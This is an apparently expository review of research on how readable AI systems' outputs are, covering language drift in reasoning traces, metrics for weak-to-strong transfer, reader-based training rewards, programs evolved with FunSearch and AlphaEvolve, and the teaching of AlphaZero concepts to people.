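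## Whether weaker models can learn from stronger models' reasoning

The school-maths solutions became readable because researchers made the training reward depend on a reader. Most *reasoning models*, which write out their working in a *reasoning trace* before giving a final answer, have had no such training. Developers train them mainly by rewarding right final answers. The trace is also an artifact, and it can be more useful than the answer because a weaker model or a person might learn a method from it.

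Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, write the expected reward in this kind of training as

$$\mathcal{R}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\sum_z \pi(z\mid x)\,\pi(y\mid x,z)\Big],$$

where $x$ is the question, $y$ the correct answer, $z$ a trace and $\pi$ the model. A trace counts only through the chance that the model itself answers correctly after writing it. If lucid English and a private shorthand serve the model equally well, they earn the same reward. Supervised training on worked examples is different, because every word of the example trace is part of the target. Sullivan and Koller prove that supervised training can move a model only a bounded distance from human language, while reward for answers sets no bound.

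They also tested whether drift happens in practice by training three small open models on GSM8K, with both reward training and supervised training. Other small models then read increasingly long portions of each trace, a tenth at a time, without seeing the question, and guessed the answer that the trace was leading to. For Llama and Gemma, traces from reward training were harder to follow than traces from supervised training. For Qwen there was almost no difference. Qwen could solve most of these problems before training, whereas the other two nearly tripled their accuracy, which suggests that drift comes from having to discover new behaviour. Three models and one set of easy problems are weak evidence for this explanation, but if it is right, drift should be worst in open-ended systems, which are meant to produce new behaviour.

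Another of their theorems looks like a proof that legibility must cost something. It states that any cap on drift lowers the best reward a model can reach. But they define drift as the divergence from what people write, traces and answers together. Suppose people get a question wrong 20 per cent of the time and a model gets it wrong with probability $\delta$. The drift is then at least

$$0.2\ln\frac{0.2}{\delta}+0.8\ln\frac{0.8}{1-\delta},$$

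which grows without limit as $\delta$ approaches zero. A model that wrote nothing but correct, perfectly ordinary human solutions would count as having drifted infinitely far. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the drift can lie entirely in the answers, and they have not tested the theorem by experiment. It shows that a model can't be always right and still resemble fallible people, which says little about whether people can read it. The practical case they cite is more relevant. DeepSeek's R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese in its traces, and a penalty for doing so made them more readable but lowered performance.

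### Finishing a stronger model's reasoning

A reasoning trace that looks clear may still leave out steps that a weaker reader needs. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) test for this by giving a weak model the first few steps of a trace that led a strong model to the right answer, then having the weak model continue from there and answer. They repeat this, adding three steps at a time, and record at which points the weak model answers correctly.

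Two scores summarise the results. Let $X$ be the set of cut points (2 per cent of the trace, 4 per cent, up to 100), and let $\mu(x)$ be the weak models' accuracy when they have read $x$ per cent. First-order transfer utility, or the transfer score for short, is the average of this accuracy over all cut points:

$$\text{transfer}=\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}\mu(x).$$

Now let $h(x)$ be the share of traces on which a weak model first succeeds at cut point $x$. Second-order transfer utility, or the spread score, is the entropy of these first successes, scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

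$$\text{spread}=\frac{-\sum_{x\in X}h(x)\log h(x)}{\log|X|}.$$

Suppose a strong model has solved four problems, and each trace is cut at five points, one after each fifth. The weak model first succeeds after two fifths of one trace, three fifths of another, four fifths of the third and all of the fourth, and it stays right at every later cut. Its accuracy at the five points is 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 per cent, so the transfer score is 50 per cent. The first successes fall equally on four of the five points, so the spread score is $\ln 4/\ln 5$, or 86 per cent. A strong model that always gave the answer in its opening sentence would have a transfer score of 100 per cent, though it taught nothing. Roytburg and colleagues added the spread score because it would be 0 in that case.

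The spread score is a weaker safeguard than it looks because it measures how much traces differ from each other, not how much progress each one makes. A model that gave the answer at a random point in each trace, with nothing useful before it, would get a perfect score, while a model whose explanations gradually led the reader to the answer, always three fifths of the way through, would get 0.

Roytburg and colleagues collected 84,396 reasoning traces from 12 open models on 5,000 competition maths problems, 448 graduate-level science questions and 1,585 logic puzzles from the law school admissions test. They left out commercial models such as GPT-5 because their developers release only summaries of the traces. The weak models given these traces were Phi-3-Mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, and a Llama model with one billion. For the transfer scores, the researchers kept only problems that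 all twelve strong models had solved, so that every model's traces were compared on the same problems.

| Model | Accuracy | Rank for short traces | Rank on transfer score | Rank on spread score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 4 | 11 | 5 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70% | 10 | 1 | 8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 11 | 3 | 10 |
| Magistral-Small | 62% | 2 | 12 | 3 |
| OpenReasoning-32B | 58% | 12 | 2 | 12 |
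| Gemma-3-12B | 49% | 1 | 7 | 2 |

The most accurate model, GPT-OSS-120B, came 11th of 12 on the transfer score. Overall, accuracy and transfer had a correlation of −0.39. Trace length was more strongly correlated with transfer, at +0.68. Gemma-3-12B's traces averaged 686 tokens (word fragments), and OpenReasoning-32B's averaged 5,716. Terse traces gave weak readers little to build on, while most of the models whose traces helped them learn were wordy and repetitive.

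Part of this split comes from measuring progress as a percentage of each trace. The first eighth of an average OpenReasoning trace is about as long as a whole Gemma-3-12B trace, so at an early cut point the weak model has far more to read from OpenReasoning. When Roytburg and colleagues adjusted for length, the ranking still resembled the original (a correlation of 0.73). It also stayed fairly similar when they counted only the portions before the right answer first appeared, and when they replaced the readers with a stronger model.

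Traces from models with high transfer scores also seem easier for weak models to check. When a weak model judged a maths trace incorrect, it was right more often if the trace came from a model with a high transfer score (a correlation of 0.90). On logic puzzles these judgements also became more reliable, but the weak model didn't catch more of the errors. On science questions the correlation disappeared after controlling for length, probably because a small model that doesn't know the facts can't check them, however clearly the trace states them.

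### Why the correlation is not a tax

Roytburg and colleagues compare twelve systems from seven companies, which differ in size, training data and how much they write. Measuring a legibility tax would require training the same system with and without a reward for helping weaker readers, and nobody did this for any of the twelve. The correlation could therefore reflect a legibility tax, or some companies' preference for short traces, which are cheaper to generate.

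The correlation is also less certain than its published interval (−0.42 to −0.36) suggests. The interval is probably that narrow because there were many traces, but the main uncertainty comes from having only twelve models. Correlating the twelve models' overall ranks for accuracy and transfer gives about −0.17, too weak to distinguish from zero with so few models. Kimi-K2-Thinking tied for third on accuracy but came first on transfer, and Magistral-Small ranked in the middle on accuracy but came last on transfer.

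Comparing models from the same family is a little closer to fair. In the GPT-OSS, Qwen3 and Gemma pairs, the more accurate model ranked one or two places lower on transfer. But DeepSeek-R1 ranked seven places above a smaller, slightly less accurate model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's traces. Roytburg and colleagues leave open whether the trade-off is inevitable or exists because developers have not tried to avoid it.

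### Illegible reasoning, or a faulty server

*Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (Jose, 2025) examined 14 models and found that DeepSeek's R1 and R1-Zero and Alibaba's QwQ often lapsed into nonsense phrases, random words and foreign characters in mid-trace, then gave a coherent final answer. Claude models were much more legible. Larger models tended to be less legible than smaller ones trained in the same way, and harder questions made traces less legible. When Jose cut the traces at the point where they became illegible and had the models answer from what was left, accuracy fell by 53 per cent. The illegible text therefore seemed to help the models answer correctly, and requiring legible traces would have made them much less accurate.

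The R1 results did not replicate when the model was run on a different host. Jose had used R1 through a commercial host, a company that runs open models on its own servers. In 2026 a researcher writing as nostalgebraist reran the experiment with Jose's code on another host and reported the results in *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*. Both hosts apparently served the same compressed version of the model. R1 attempted 100 graduate-level science questions three times each, with the multiple-choice options removed, and another model, GPT-4o, graded the traces for illegibility.

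| | Jose's host | The rerun's host |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility score (higher is worse) | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Traces scoring 7 or more | 20.3% | 0% |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Partially correct answers | 23.1% | 30.8% |
| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

No trace in the rerun scored above 5 for illegibility. Accuracy improved most on the questions whose original traces had been least legible. Where those traces had averaged 7 or more, 78 per cent of the original answers were wrong, against 48 per cent in the rerun. On this reading, a badly configured server caused much of the gibberish and also made the answers worse. A separate post, *What counts as illegible reasoning?*, describes similar trouble reproducing illegible reasoning with open models.

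Jose replied that the rerun was convincing, that bad hosting had contaminated the results, and that the evidence did not support some of the paper's claims. Jose still thought that illegible text may help a model reach the answer, even if legible text would have helped more. In an earlier test with 100 attempts at each of 100 questions, Jose had found very little overall relation between how legible a trace was and whether its answer was right.

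This exchange separates two comparisons that the 53 per cent figure combined. Cutting a trace short shows what the model loses by reasoning less. The legibility tax is what it would lose by reasoning legibly with no limit on length, and nostalgebraist suggests measuring that by having the model write many traces and keeping only the readable ones. Nobody in the exchange ran that experiment. The comparison of R1 on two hosts is an accidental substitute, and the more legible version was also more accurate. But the difference came from the server, not from a demand for legibility, so the comparison can't measure the tax.

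Other evidence also suggests that R1's traces are readable when the model runs properly. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, had an AI rater score traces from correct solutions to very hard problems. R1 received 99.2 per cent for legibility and GPT-OSS-120B 99.7. Since GPT-OSS-120B came 11th on the transfer score, a trace can be easy to follow and still give a weaker model little help. The rater assumed a reader with the expertise of the person who had asked the question, and a one-billion-parameter model has much less.

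Strange traces also occur without a faulty server. Even nostalgebraist finds that the traces of OpenAI's o3 turn into near-nonsense on hard science questions. *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Jiao, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) reports that, more recently, GPT-6 Astra planned its moves in a set of puzzle games in an algebraic shorthand it had invented. We can't tell by looking at such a shorthand whether it makes the model better at the task or is only what unconstrained training happened to produce.

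### Paying a model to be understood

Several groups have trained models with rewards that depend on a reader, which makes it possible to measure the cost directly. An early attempt, *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling* (Cetin, Zhao and Tang, 2025), avoided the question of cost by training a seven-billion-parameter model purely as a teacher. The model received each problem with its solution and wrote an explanation connecting them. Its reward rose with the probability that a student model gave to the correct solution after reading the explanation. The reward fell when the explanation contained steps to which the student model gave a low probability based on the question and the preceding text. This penalty stops the teacher from simply repeating the answer.

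Cetin and colleagues then trained new student models on the explanations. Seven-billion-parameter students averaged 49.5 per cent on three hard tests, against 46.6 per cent for students trained on the same questions with cleaned-up reasoning traces from much larger models. So a small specialist model can teach better than a much stronger problem-solver. But the teacher never had to solve the problems itself, so the experiment can't measure any loss of problem-solving ability. Kim and Lee's translator likewise didn't need to find the answers it explained.

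The comparison also does not show how much the students learned from the explanations themselves. *Beyond the Answer* (2026) defines the teaching value of traces as the difference between a student trained on them and an identical student trained on the same questions and answers without them. This is a stricter measure of learning than the transfer score, whose readers see a trace while working on a problem but keep nothing from it for the next one.

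Other experiments train the stronger model to write reasoning that a weaker one can continue. In *Tandem Training for Language Models* (West, Anderson and colleagues, 2025), a strong model shared the writing of each solution with a weaker one whose weights stayed fixed. Because the weaker model could take over at any moment, the strong model learned to drop jargon on GSM8K problems while keeping its accuracy high. Jiao and colleagues applied the idea to competition maths, pairing a four-billion-parameter Qwen model (the senior) with a frozen copy of it from before training (the junior). At each new word, a coin flip decides which of them writes next. A program marks the finished solution, and only the senior is trained on the result.

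The scores measure how often at least one of four attempts was right. Working alone, the senior scored 54.9 per cent and a model trained for correctness in the usual way scored 55.6, a difference well within the margin of error of about two points. When the senior and junior took turns writing one step of reasoning each, they kept 99.8 per cent of the senior's solo score. The ordinary model kept 94.3 per cent when it shared the work in the same way. The junior also predicted the senior's words a little better than the ordinary model's.

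The method used to encourage compatibility made a large difference. Jiao and colleagues also tried penalising the model directly for departing from the junior's word choices. A weak penalty did nothing useful, and a strong one made the traces more predictable but cut the solo score by more than five points. Shared writing penalises only departures that make the pair fail, so the senior can keep any new habit that the junior can work with. It took 9.4 hours of training to reach the chosen version of the model, compared with 7.8 hours without shared writing, an increase of about 20 per cent.

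Jiao and colleagues caution that success in shared writing doesn't prove that the junior understands the senior, because the senior may be repairing the junior's mistakes. *Beyond Correctness* (Lee, Abbasloo and colleagues, 2026) prevents such repairs by cutting off the larger model's trace at a random point between 30 and 90 per cent of the way through and having a smaller, frozen model finish it alone. The larger model earns most of its reward when the smaller one gets the right answer. *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses three listener models of about the same size as the speaker, including a copy of it. The speaker is rewarded when listeners who continue its unfinished trace reach the same answer it did, right or wrong.

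| Experiment | Model trained | Readers | Trained only for correctness | Trained with readers | Tax in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiao and colleagues, shared writing | Qwen3-4B | its own earlier self | 55.6 | 54.9 | 0.7 |
| Jiao and colleagues, strong penalty | Qwen3-4B | its own earlier self | 55.6 | 50.2 | 5.4 |
| Lee and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | 76.2 | 77.0 | −0.8 |
| Lee and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.2-3B | 76.2 | 74.0 | 2.2 |
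| Lee and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.2-3B | 50.0 | 45.0 | 5.0 |
| Sivakumaran and colleagues, full method | Qwen3-14B | three 14B models | 54.0 | 53.0 | 1.0 |
| Sivakumaran and colleagues, full method | Phi-4 | three 14B models | 54.6 | 53.0 | 1.6 |

(The scores for Jiao and colleagues count the best of four attempts, and those for Sivakumaran and colleagues are averages over four tests of reasoning.)

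Lee and colleagues' Qwen model trained faster with a reader from its own family and became slightly more accurate. It matched the ordinary model's accuracy in about two and a half times fewer steps, with 7 per cent more computing per step. The gain on this test was small, and would be only 0.2 points if the ordinary model scored 76.8, as another of their tables reports, instead of 76.2. On school maths the gain was larger, 92.0 per cent against 89.4. The Llama model lost five points on single attempts, but it beat the ordinary model, 63.4 to 59.8, when the researchers drew 64 answers and took the most common one. Whether the Llama model became less accurate therefore depends on how many answers the user draws.

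Sivakumaran and colleagues show most clearly that the loss in accuracy can depend on the training method. Rewarding only agreement with listeners left their models five to six points below models trained for correctness. Adding a correctness reward didn't help much, because the two rewards conflicted and accuracy stopped improving. The full method trains for agreement first, then separately adjusts only the words of the final answer. This reduced the gap to between one and two points, though the method still scored below correctness-only training in seven of eight comparisons.

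In these experiments, the reader of the unfinished trace was always another model, often one closely related to the writer, and never a person. Making the trace understandable lowered accuracy by between zero and about five points and added some training time, though in one experiment a better method removed most of the loss. The loss was much smaller than the 20 points in the first school-maths game, but here the readers cooperated with the writer and did not have to detect deception. The readers were also either frozen or trained only once on a fixed set of explanations, so no experiment shows whether the loss would shrink further as a reader adapted to the writer's style.

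## Programs found by evolutionary search

Reasoning traces can become hard to follow because ordinary training never rewards a model for being understood. One way to keep an AI system's work readable is to fix its form in advance. Since 2023, several systems have done this by evolving source code, which people can read as well as run. A language model proposes changes to a program, an automatic scorer runs each new version, and the better versions become starting points for further changes.

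### How FunSearch works

The later systems build on FunSearch, which Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) at Google DeepMind introduced in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*. The user writes a function that scores any proposed solution, and a skeleton program with one short function left to improve. FunSearch evolves only that function. It keeps several separate populations of programs, known as islands, and repeats four steps:

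1. It picks an island and takes two programs from it, favouring high scorers.
2. It puts both in a prompt, the worse one first, followed by the heading of a new, empty function.
3. A language model fills in the new function.
4. An evaluator runs the result. It discards any program that crashes, takes too long or gives an invalid answer, and adds the rest to the island with their scores.

Every four hours, FunSearch clears the half of its islands whose best programs score lowest and restarts each one from the best program of a surviving island. The published results took about a million samples from Codey, a fast code-writing model with no special training on the problems.

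FunSearch also has a mild preference for short programs. It groups programs that get identical scores on every test input, then picks a program from a group with probability proportional to $e^{-d/T}$. The variable $d$ is how much longer the program is than the shortest in the group, relative to the lengths of the programs in it, and $T$ is a constant that the researchers choose. Programs of similar length therefore have similar chances. Since all members of a group score the same, this preference never favors a shorter program over a better one.

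### A symmetry in the code

The cap set problem is to find the largest number of points one can choose from a grid so that no three lie on a line. The grid has $n$ dimensions with three positions in each, and lines wrap around at the edges. In two dimensions, the grid has nine points and the answer is four. Nobody knows the answer beyond six dimensions. FunSearch's skeleton adds points one at a time, always taking the allowed point with the highest priority, and the evolved function sets the priorities. In eight dimensions, 4 of 140 runs found a set of 512 points, larger than any known before. The researchers then simplified the program by hand into an explicit description of the set.

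Mathematicians also want to know how fast the largest cap set grows as dimensions are added. If $c_n$ is its size in $n$ dimensions, the capacity is $C=\sup_n c_n^{1/n}$, roughly the growth factor per dimension. It is at most 2.756, and before FunSearch the best lower bound was 2.2180. Such bounds come from *admissible sets*, which are recipes for combining small cap sets into large ones. Romera-Paredes and colleagues improved the bound in stages:

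1. FunSearch evolved a function that builds a new admissible set of vectors with 12 coordinates, which raised the bound to 2.2184.
2. Reading the function, the researchers noticed that it handled the coordinates in four groups of three (the first, fifth and ninth together, and so on).
3. They checked the set and found that rotating the coordinates within any group leaves it unchanged.
4. They had FunSearch search only for sets with this kind of symmetry. The search space was much smaller, so they could go up to 15 coordinates and then 24, which gave bounds of 2.2195 and 2.2202.

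About four fifths of the total improvement of 0.0022 came after someone read the code, so legibility helped in this case. The researchers did not test whether an unrestricted search would have caught up with more computing, or whether a program could have detected the symmetry directly from the list of vectors. Still, the program that generates the final set of 237,984 vectors is only a few lines long, and a person would probably not notice much in the list itself.

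Short programs have been useful to other mathematicians too. *AI and humanity's long conversation* (2026) reports a search, within a family of graphs, for large hypercubes that a short Python program can describe. FunSearch, and later AlphaEvolve, found hypercubes of much higher dimension than the mathematicians had expected.

### AlphaEvolve and a scheduling rule

AlphaEvolve is FunSearch's successor at Google DeepMind. According to *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025), the system can evolve whole files of hundreds of lines in any language, while FunSearch evolved a single Python function of 10 to 20 lines. AlphaEvolve also uses much stronger models, needs thousands of samples instead of millions, can spend hours testing one program, and can improve several scores at once.

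One of its first products is a rule that helps assign jobs to machines in Google's data centres. A machine may run out of memory while it still has idle processors, which then go to waste. For each machine that could take a job, let $c$ be the share of its free processors that the job would use, and $m$ the share of its free memory. The evolved rule gives the machine the score

$$-\left(c+m+\frac{m}{c}+\frac{c}{m}\right),$$

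and the scheduler prefers the machine with the highest score, among other objectives.

Suppose a job needs 2 processors and 8 gigabytes of memory. A machine with 4 processors and 16 gigabytes free scores −3, because the job would use half of each. A machine with 20 processors and 16 gigabytes free scores −5.8, because the job would use half of its memory and leave 18 processors with only 8 gigabytes. A machine with 40 processors and 160 gigabytes free scores −2.1 and ranks first. The terms $c/m$ and $m/c$ penalise lopsided use, and the terms $c$ and $m$ favour machines with more room. Anyone who remembers some school algebra can work this out, though the code is slightly misleading because it calls $c$ and $m$ "residuals", which suggests what is left over, when they measure what the job would use.

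AlphaEvolve started from the scheduling rule already in use and tested new ones in a simulator on past workloads. The researchers then checked the best one on recent workloads that the search had not seen. After Google adopted the rule across its data centres, measurements showed that it recovered an average of 0.7 per cent of the company's computing resources. The rule had been in production for more than a year when Google DeepMind (2025) announced AlphaEvolve. A bad rule could waste resources, but it couldn't send a job to a machine unable to run it, because it only ranks machines that the scheduler has already approved.

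Novikov and colleagues say that Google chose this code over a deep reinforcement learning approach, in which a neural network would have learned to make the choices. They say the code was easier to interpret, debug, predict and deploy, and also performed better. By this account, the legibility tax was negative. But they give no score for the neural network and don't say how much effort went into it, so the size of the advantage is unknown.

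### Programs against neural networks

*Code Evolution for Control* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o to evolve Python programs for LunarLander, a standard simulation in which a controller must land a small spacecraft on a pad. The paper compared the programs' scores with those of a neural network trained with PPO, a common reinforcement learning method. Each approach used about a million simulated time steps.

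| | Evolved program | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 144 | 214 |
| Successful landings | 70% | 60% |
| Size | 59 lines | about 10,000 parameters |

The program divides the descent into three phases by altitude. High up, for example, it fires the main engine if the craft is falling faster than a set speed, and otherwise corrects any tilt. An engineer can read a rule like this and change its speed threshold without retraining anything.

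The readable, evolved program's average reward was 70 points lower than the neural network's, a drop of a third, but it landed at least as often. Guo and colleagues put most weight on the landings, but the gap in reward is large enough to take more seriously. They scored each program on ten simulated flights, and if they also counted landings on ten flights, the difference between 70 and 60 per cent is a single landing. The evolved program is also the best that a long search found, and picking the best of many noisy scores tends to overstate how good the winner is.

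Much of that gap may be avoidable, since more search reduced it. With about 45 calls to the language model, the best of three evolutionary methods averaged 67 points, and with 200 calls it reached 144. GPT-4o was also an old model by 2026, and Novikov and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve's results improved with stronger models. *Multimodal LLM-assisted Evolutionary Search for Programmatic Control Policies* (2025) reports evolved programs that perform about as well as PPO. These are small control problems, though, so the results provide little evidence about tasks such as recognising faces, for which nobody has written a competitive program of readable length.

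Cognitive scientists model how people and animals learn from rewards, and their readable models have long predicted behaviour less well than neural networks. Castro, Tomasev and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Symbolic Cognitive Models from Human and Animal Behavior*, adapted FunSearch to write such models as short programs. *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning* describes a later system, DataDIVER, which scores programs for simplicity as well as for how well they fit the data. The paper considers a small loss of accuracy acceptable because basic science aims at understanding as well as prediction. *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026) adds checks that human modellers would normally make before accepting a model.

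### Readable code that experts could not explain

Romera-Paredes and colleagues observed that FunSearch's programs tend to be interpretable. Their other main example was online bin packing, in which items of different sizes arrive one at a time and must go into as few bins as possible. The usual method, *best fit*, puts each item into the fullest bin that still has room. FunSearch's rules did better, and on one test with 100,000 items its rule used 0.03 per cent more bins than a theoretical minimum, while best fit used 3.79 per cent more.

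In *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem*, the scheduling researchers Herrmann and Pallez (2025) tried to work out why. The first rule was fairly easy to explain. It is a list of conditions for bins of capacity 150 and items between 20 and 100 in size. An item goes into a bin where it would leave a gap of 7 or less, if there is one, and otherwise into a bin where it would leave more than 21. For example, an item of size 60 would go into a bin with 64 free, or failing that one with 85 free, but never into one with 75 free, because no item is small enough to fill the remaining gap of 15. About half of the program's conditions never affect the outcome.

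The second rule, for a different mix of sizes, is only a few lines long but much harder to understand. With item size $s$, bin capacity $c$ and free space $b$, it starts from a score that simplifies to

$$\frac{(c-b)^2}{s}+\frac{(s+1)\,b^2}{s^3}.$$

It then reverses the sign for every bin that the item would not fill exactly, and finally subtracts from each bin's score the score of the bin before it in the list. The order of the list has no obvious connection to packing. Herrmann and Pallez could not explain the rule any further by reading the code, so they compared its choices with those of a simpler method, item by item. They found that the rule mostly avoids leaving gaps smaller than about 20, a number that appears nowhere in the code. This description is only approximate. They point out that they would have had to study a black box in the same way.

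Another group's system, Evolution of Heuristics, evolves a plain-language description alongside each program, but its bin-packing rule was also hard to explain.

All three rules rely on the same idea, which Herrmann and Pallez wrote as a rule with two thresholds. Their rule puts an item in a bin where it fits very tightly. If there is no such bin, the rule uses one that would still have plenty of space left, and otherwise it opens a new bin. Tuning the thresholds took a few minutes on a laptop.

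| Rule | Item sizes | Bins saved compared with best fit |
|---|---|---|
| FunSearch, list of conditions | 20 to 100, equally likely | 2.0% |
| Two thresholds | 20 to 100, equally likely | 2.7% |
| FunSearch, formula | bell-shaped (Weibull) | about 3.3% |
| Evolution of Heuristics | bell-shaped (Weibull) | about 3.2% |
| Two thresholds | bell-shaped (Weibull) | 3.4% |

The obscure rules therefore performed no better for being obscure. Herrmann and Pallez chose the best thresholds separately for each mix of sizes, which may explain the simple rule's smallest margins, but it at least matches the obscure rules. Once retuned, it also works on other mixes, provided there are many items and few very small ones, while FunSearch's rules do badly on other mixes. *Beyond the Hype* (2025) had already questioned how well evolved rules generalise, noting that each test used only five examples, all with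 the same distribution of sizes.

The criticism of FunSearch is fair for the formula but less so for the list of conditions. Romera-Paredes and colleagues noticed the tight-fit strategy in several programs in 2023, so the readable rule did convey its main idea. Herrmann and Pallez also admit that knowing best fit could be beaten probably helped them. Even a program that nobody understands can show where a better method exists, and people may then find a readable one.

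Readable code also helps people spot rules that work only on the problem being tested. *Refining Integration-by-Parts Reduction of Feynman Integrals with Machine Learning* (2025) applied FunSearch to a calculation in particle physics. Some of the programs contained odd conditions that happened to help on that problem, but an expert could tell that they would probably be useless elsewhere. If a neural network had learned the same conditions, people might not have noticed.

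### Whether programs stay readable as they grow

*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu et al., 2026) provides the best evidence on how much programs grow during search. It covers 121 runs of four evolutionary systems, each lasting 100 rounds. On maths problems, the best program at the end was typically 1.33 times as long as the starting program and contained 1.70 times as many numerical constants. On programming-contest problems, which started from long programs, neither length nor the number of constants changed much. The maths programs therefore gained constants faster than they gained length, and constants are often the hardest part of a program to explain. For example, the threshold of 21 in the bin-packing rule makes sense only to somebody who knows that the smallest item is 20.

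The language model may not need to find most of these numbers itself. Pelleriti and colleagues took programs from the middle of their runs and tuned the constants with a standard method, using only 24 trials per program. In 13 of 15 cases, the tuned program matched or beat the best program evolution had found by the end of the run. A reader could therefore study a shorter program from earlier in the search, leave the constants to a tuner, and lose little or nothing. The language models also wasted effort by restoring deleted code, as about 30 per cent of the lines they added were exact copies of lines they had deleted earlier in the same lineage.

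Guo and colleagues report that longer searches produced shorter code, with the lander program shrinking from 80 lines to 59. Their table contradicts this, giving 30 to 50 lines for the programs from the shorter searches. Line count is also a poor measure of readability. The bin-packing formula, for example, is shorter than the list of conditions but far harder to understand. None of these studies measured how well people understood the programs.

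Designers can also reward simplicity directly. AlphaEvolve can have a language model grade programs on properties such as simplicity, and the search uses the grade as an extra score. Novikov and colleagues found that adding scores often improves the main one, perhaps because it keeps the population varied. Rewarding simplicity might therefore sometimes help, but they did not test it separately. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes the system as using program length and complexity to keep its population diverse. This does not penalize length, because long programs are kept alongside short ones, so the effect of a real length penalty on scores remains an open question. The closest test suggests that a penalty could lower scores. When Novikov and colleagues let AlphaEvolve change only one function in a matrix multiplication program, instead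 of the whole file, the results were clearly worse.

### When the code is not the product

For some problems, a readable program produces an unreadable result. The cap set program describes its set directly, so anyone who understands the code understands the set. But Novikov and colleagues suspect that this approach suits problems with symmetrical solutions, and that for others it is better to evolve a program that searches for a solution. AlphaEvolve did this when it found a way to multiply two $4\times4$ matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 algorithm needs. The evolved code is a search procedure that uses random noise and changing penalties, and its result is a long table of coefficients. Anyone can check the table by multiplying out the terms, but reading the search code doesn't show why 48 multiplications are enough.

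Code can also be hard for people to read. AlphaEvolve sped up an important calculation inside language models by 32 per cent by editing compiler-generated low-level instructions, which engineers normally inspect only when something goes wrong. Human experts still confirmed that the final version was correct for all possible inputs. The speedup suggests that editing only ordinary source code can result in slower programs, though nobody tried to reach the same speed that way.

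These cases have become more common as the systems have spread. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), a review of the system's first year, reports improvements to neural networks for correcting errors in DNA sequences and for managing power grids. The improved power-grid network found workable solutions to over 88 per cent of problems, up from 14 per cent. People can read the evolved code, but the trained network is as opaque as any other. The review also mentions a chip circuit that Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, called "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that the company built it into its next processors.

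Google opened AlphaEvolve to all its cloud customers in July 2026. In *We're rolling out AlphaEvolve widely to solve Google Cloud customers' hardest problems*, Beyer (2026), the product manager, stressed that it returns human-readable code. According to Google Cloud, the payments company Klarna searched nearly 6,000 programs in three weeks and doubled the speed of a training system. Its engineers said that "no engineer would have tried" some of the changes. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open alternative, matches or beats AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine problems.

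Other recent systems make the programs easier to follow, or at least leave readers less to work through. *Magellan* (2026) uses AlphaEvolve to write decision rules for compilers and can leave the numerical settings to a separate tuning program, an approach much like the one Pelleriti and colleagues' results support. *EvoMaestro* (2026) is a tool for people who can judge the scientific ideas but may need help connecting them to the generated code. These systems also require human effort beyond reading the programs. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) found that experts using AlphaEvolve for mathematics spent many months working out how to state their goals so that the search would produce valid solutions.

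In all these systems, programmers and experts in the problem must be able to read the source code, but nobody tests whether they understand a program before accepting it. The measured loss in performance ranged from none in bin packing to a third of the average reward in LunarLander, and the cap set and scheduling programs did better than the alternatives. Longer searches reduced the loss in LunarLander, and in bin packing two people found a simpler rule that performed as well as the obscure program.

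## Chess and Go players learning from superhuman programs

Researchers can use chess and Go to test whether people learn from what an AI system produces, because game records contain every move and a program much stronger than any person can evaluate each one. Hughes and colleagues use Google DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo as an example of an open-ended system. Its artifacts are the successive versions of itself that training produces. Human experts find these versions novel because new ones keep beating people who have studied the old ones, and learnable because studying them improves the experts' play.

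In March 2016, the Go program AlphaGo beat the former world champion Lee Sedol. Its most famous move, move 37 of the second game, surprised both Lee and the commentators. Anyone could copy the move, but the idea behind it was harder to grasp. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to extract such ideas systematically from AlphaZero and teach them to chess champions.

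### Searching for ideas that people lack

AlphaZero combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates who is winning, with a search that tries out continuations. In any position the search ends up with a line of play it prefers and others it rejects. Schut and colleagues looked for a pattern of network activity that separates the two. Let $z_t^+$ be the activity in one layer of the network after $t$ moves of the preferred line, and $z_t^-$ the activity after $t$ moves of a rejected one. They solve

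$$\min_v \|v\|_1 \quad\text{such that}\quad v\cdot z_t^+ \ge v\cdot z_t^- \ \text{ for all } t\le T.$$

The vector $v$ represents a candidate *concept*. The constraint requires the concept to be at least as present at every step of the preferred line as in the rejected one. Minimising $\|v\|_1$, the sum of the absolute values of the entries, keeps most entries at zero. As written, a vector of all zeros would satisfy the constraint, so a working version needs some margin. Suppose a layer had three units, with activity (5, 2, 7) and then (6, 2, 7) along the preferred line, and (3, 2, 9) and then (3, 2, 8) along the rejected one. A vector with a positive entry for the first unit and zeros elsewhere separates the lines. For plans that are good because they avoid something, the inequality is reversed.

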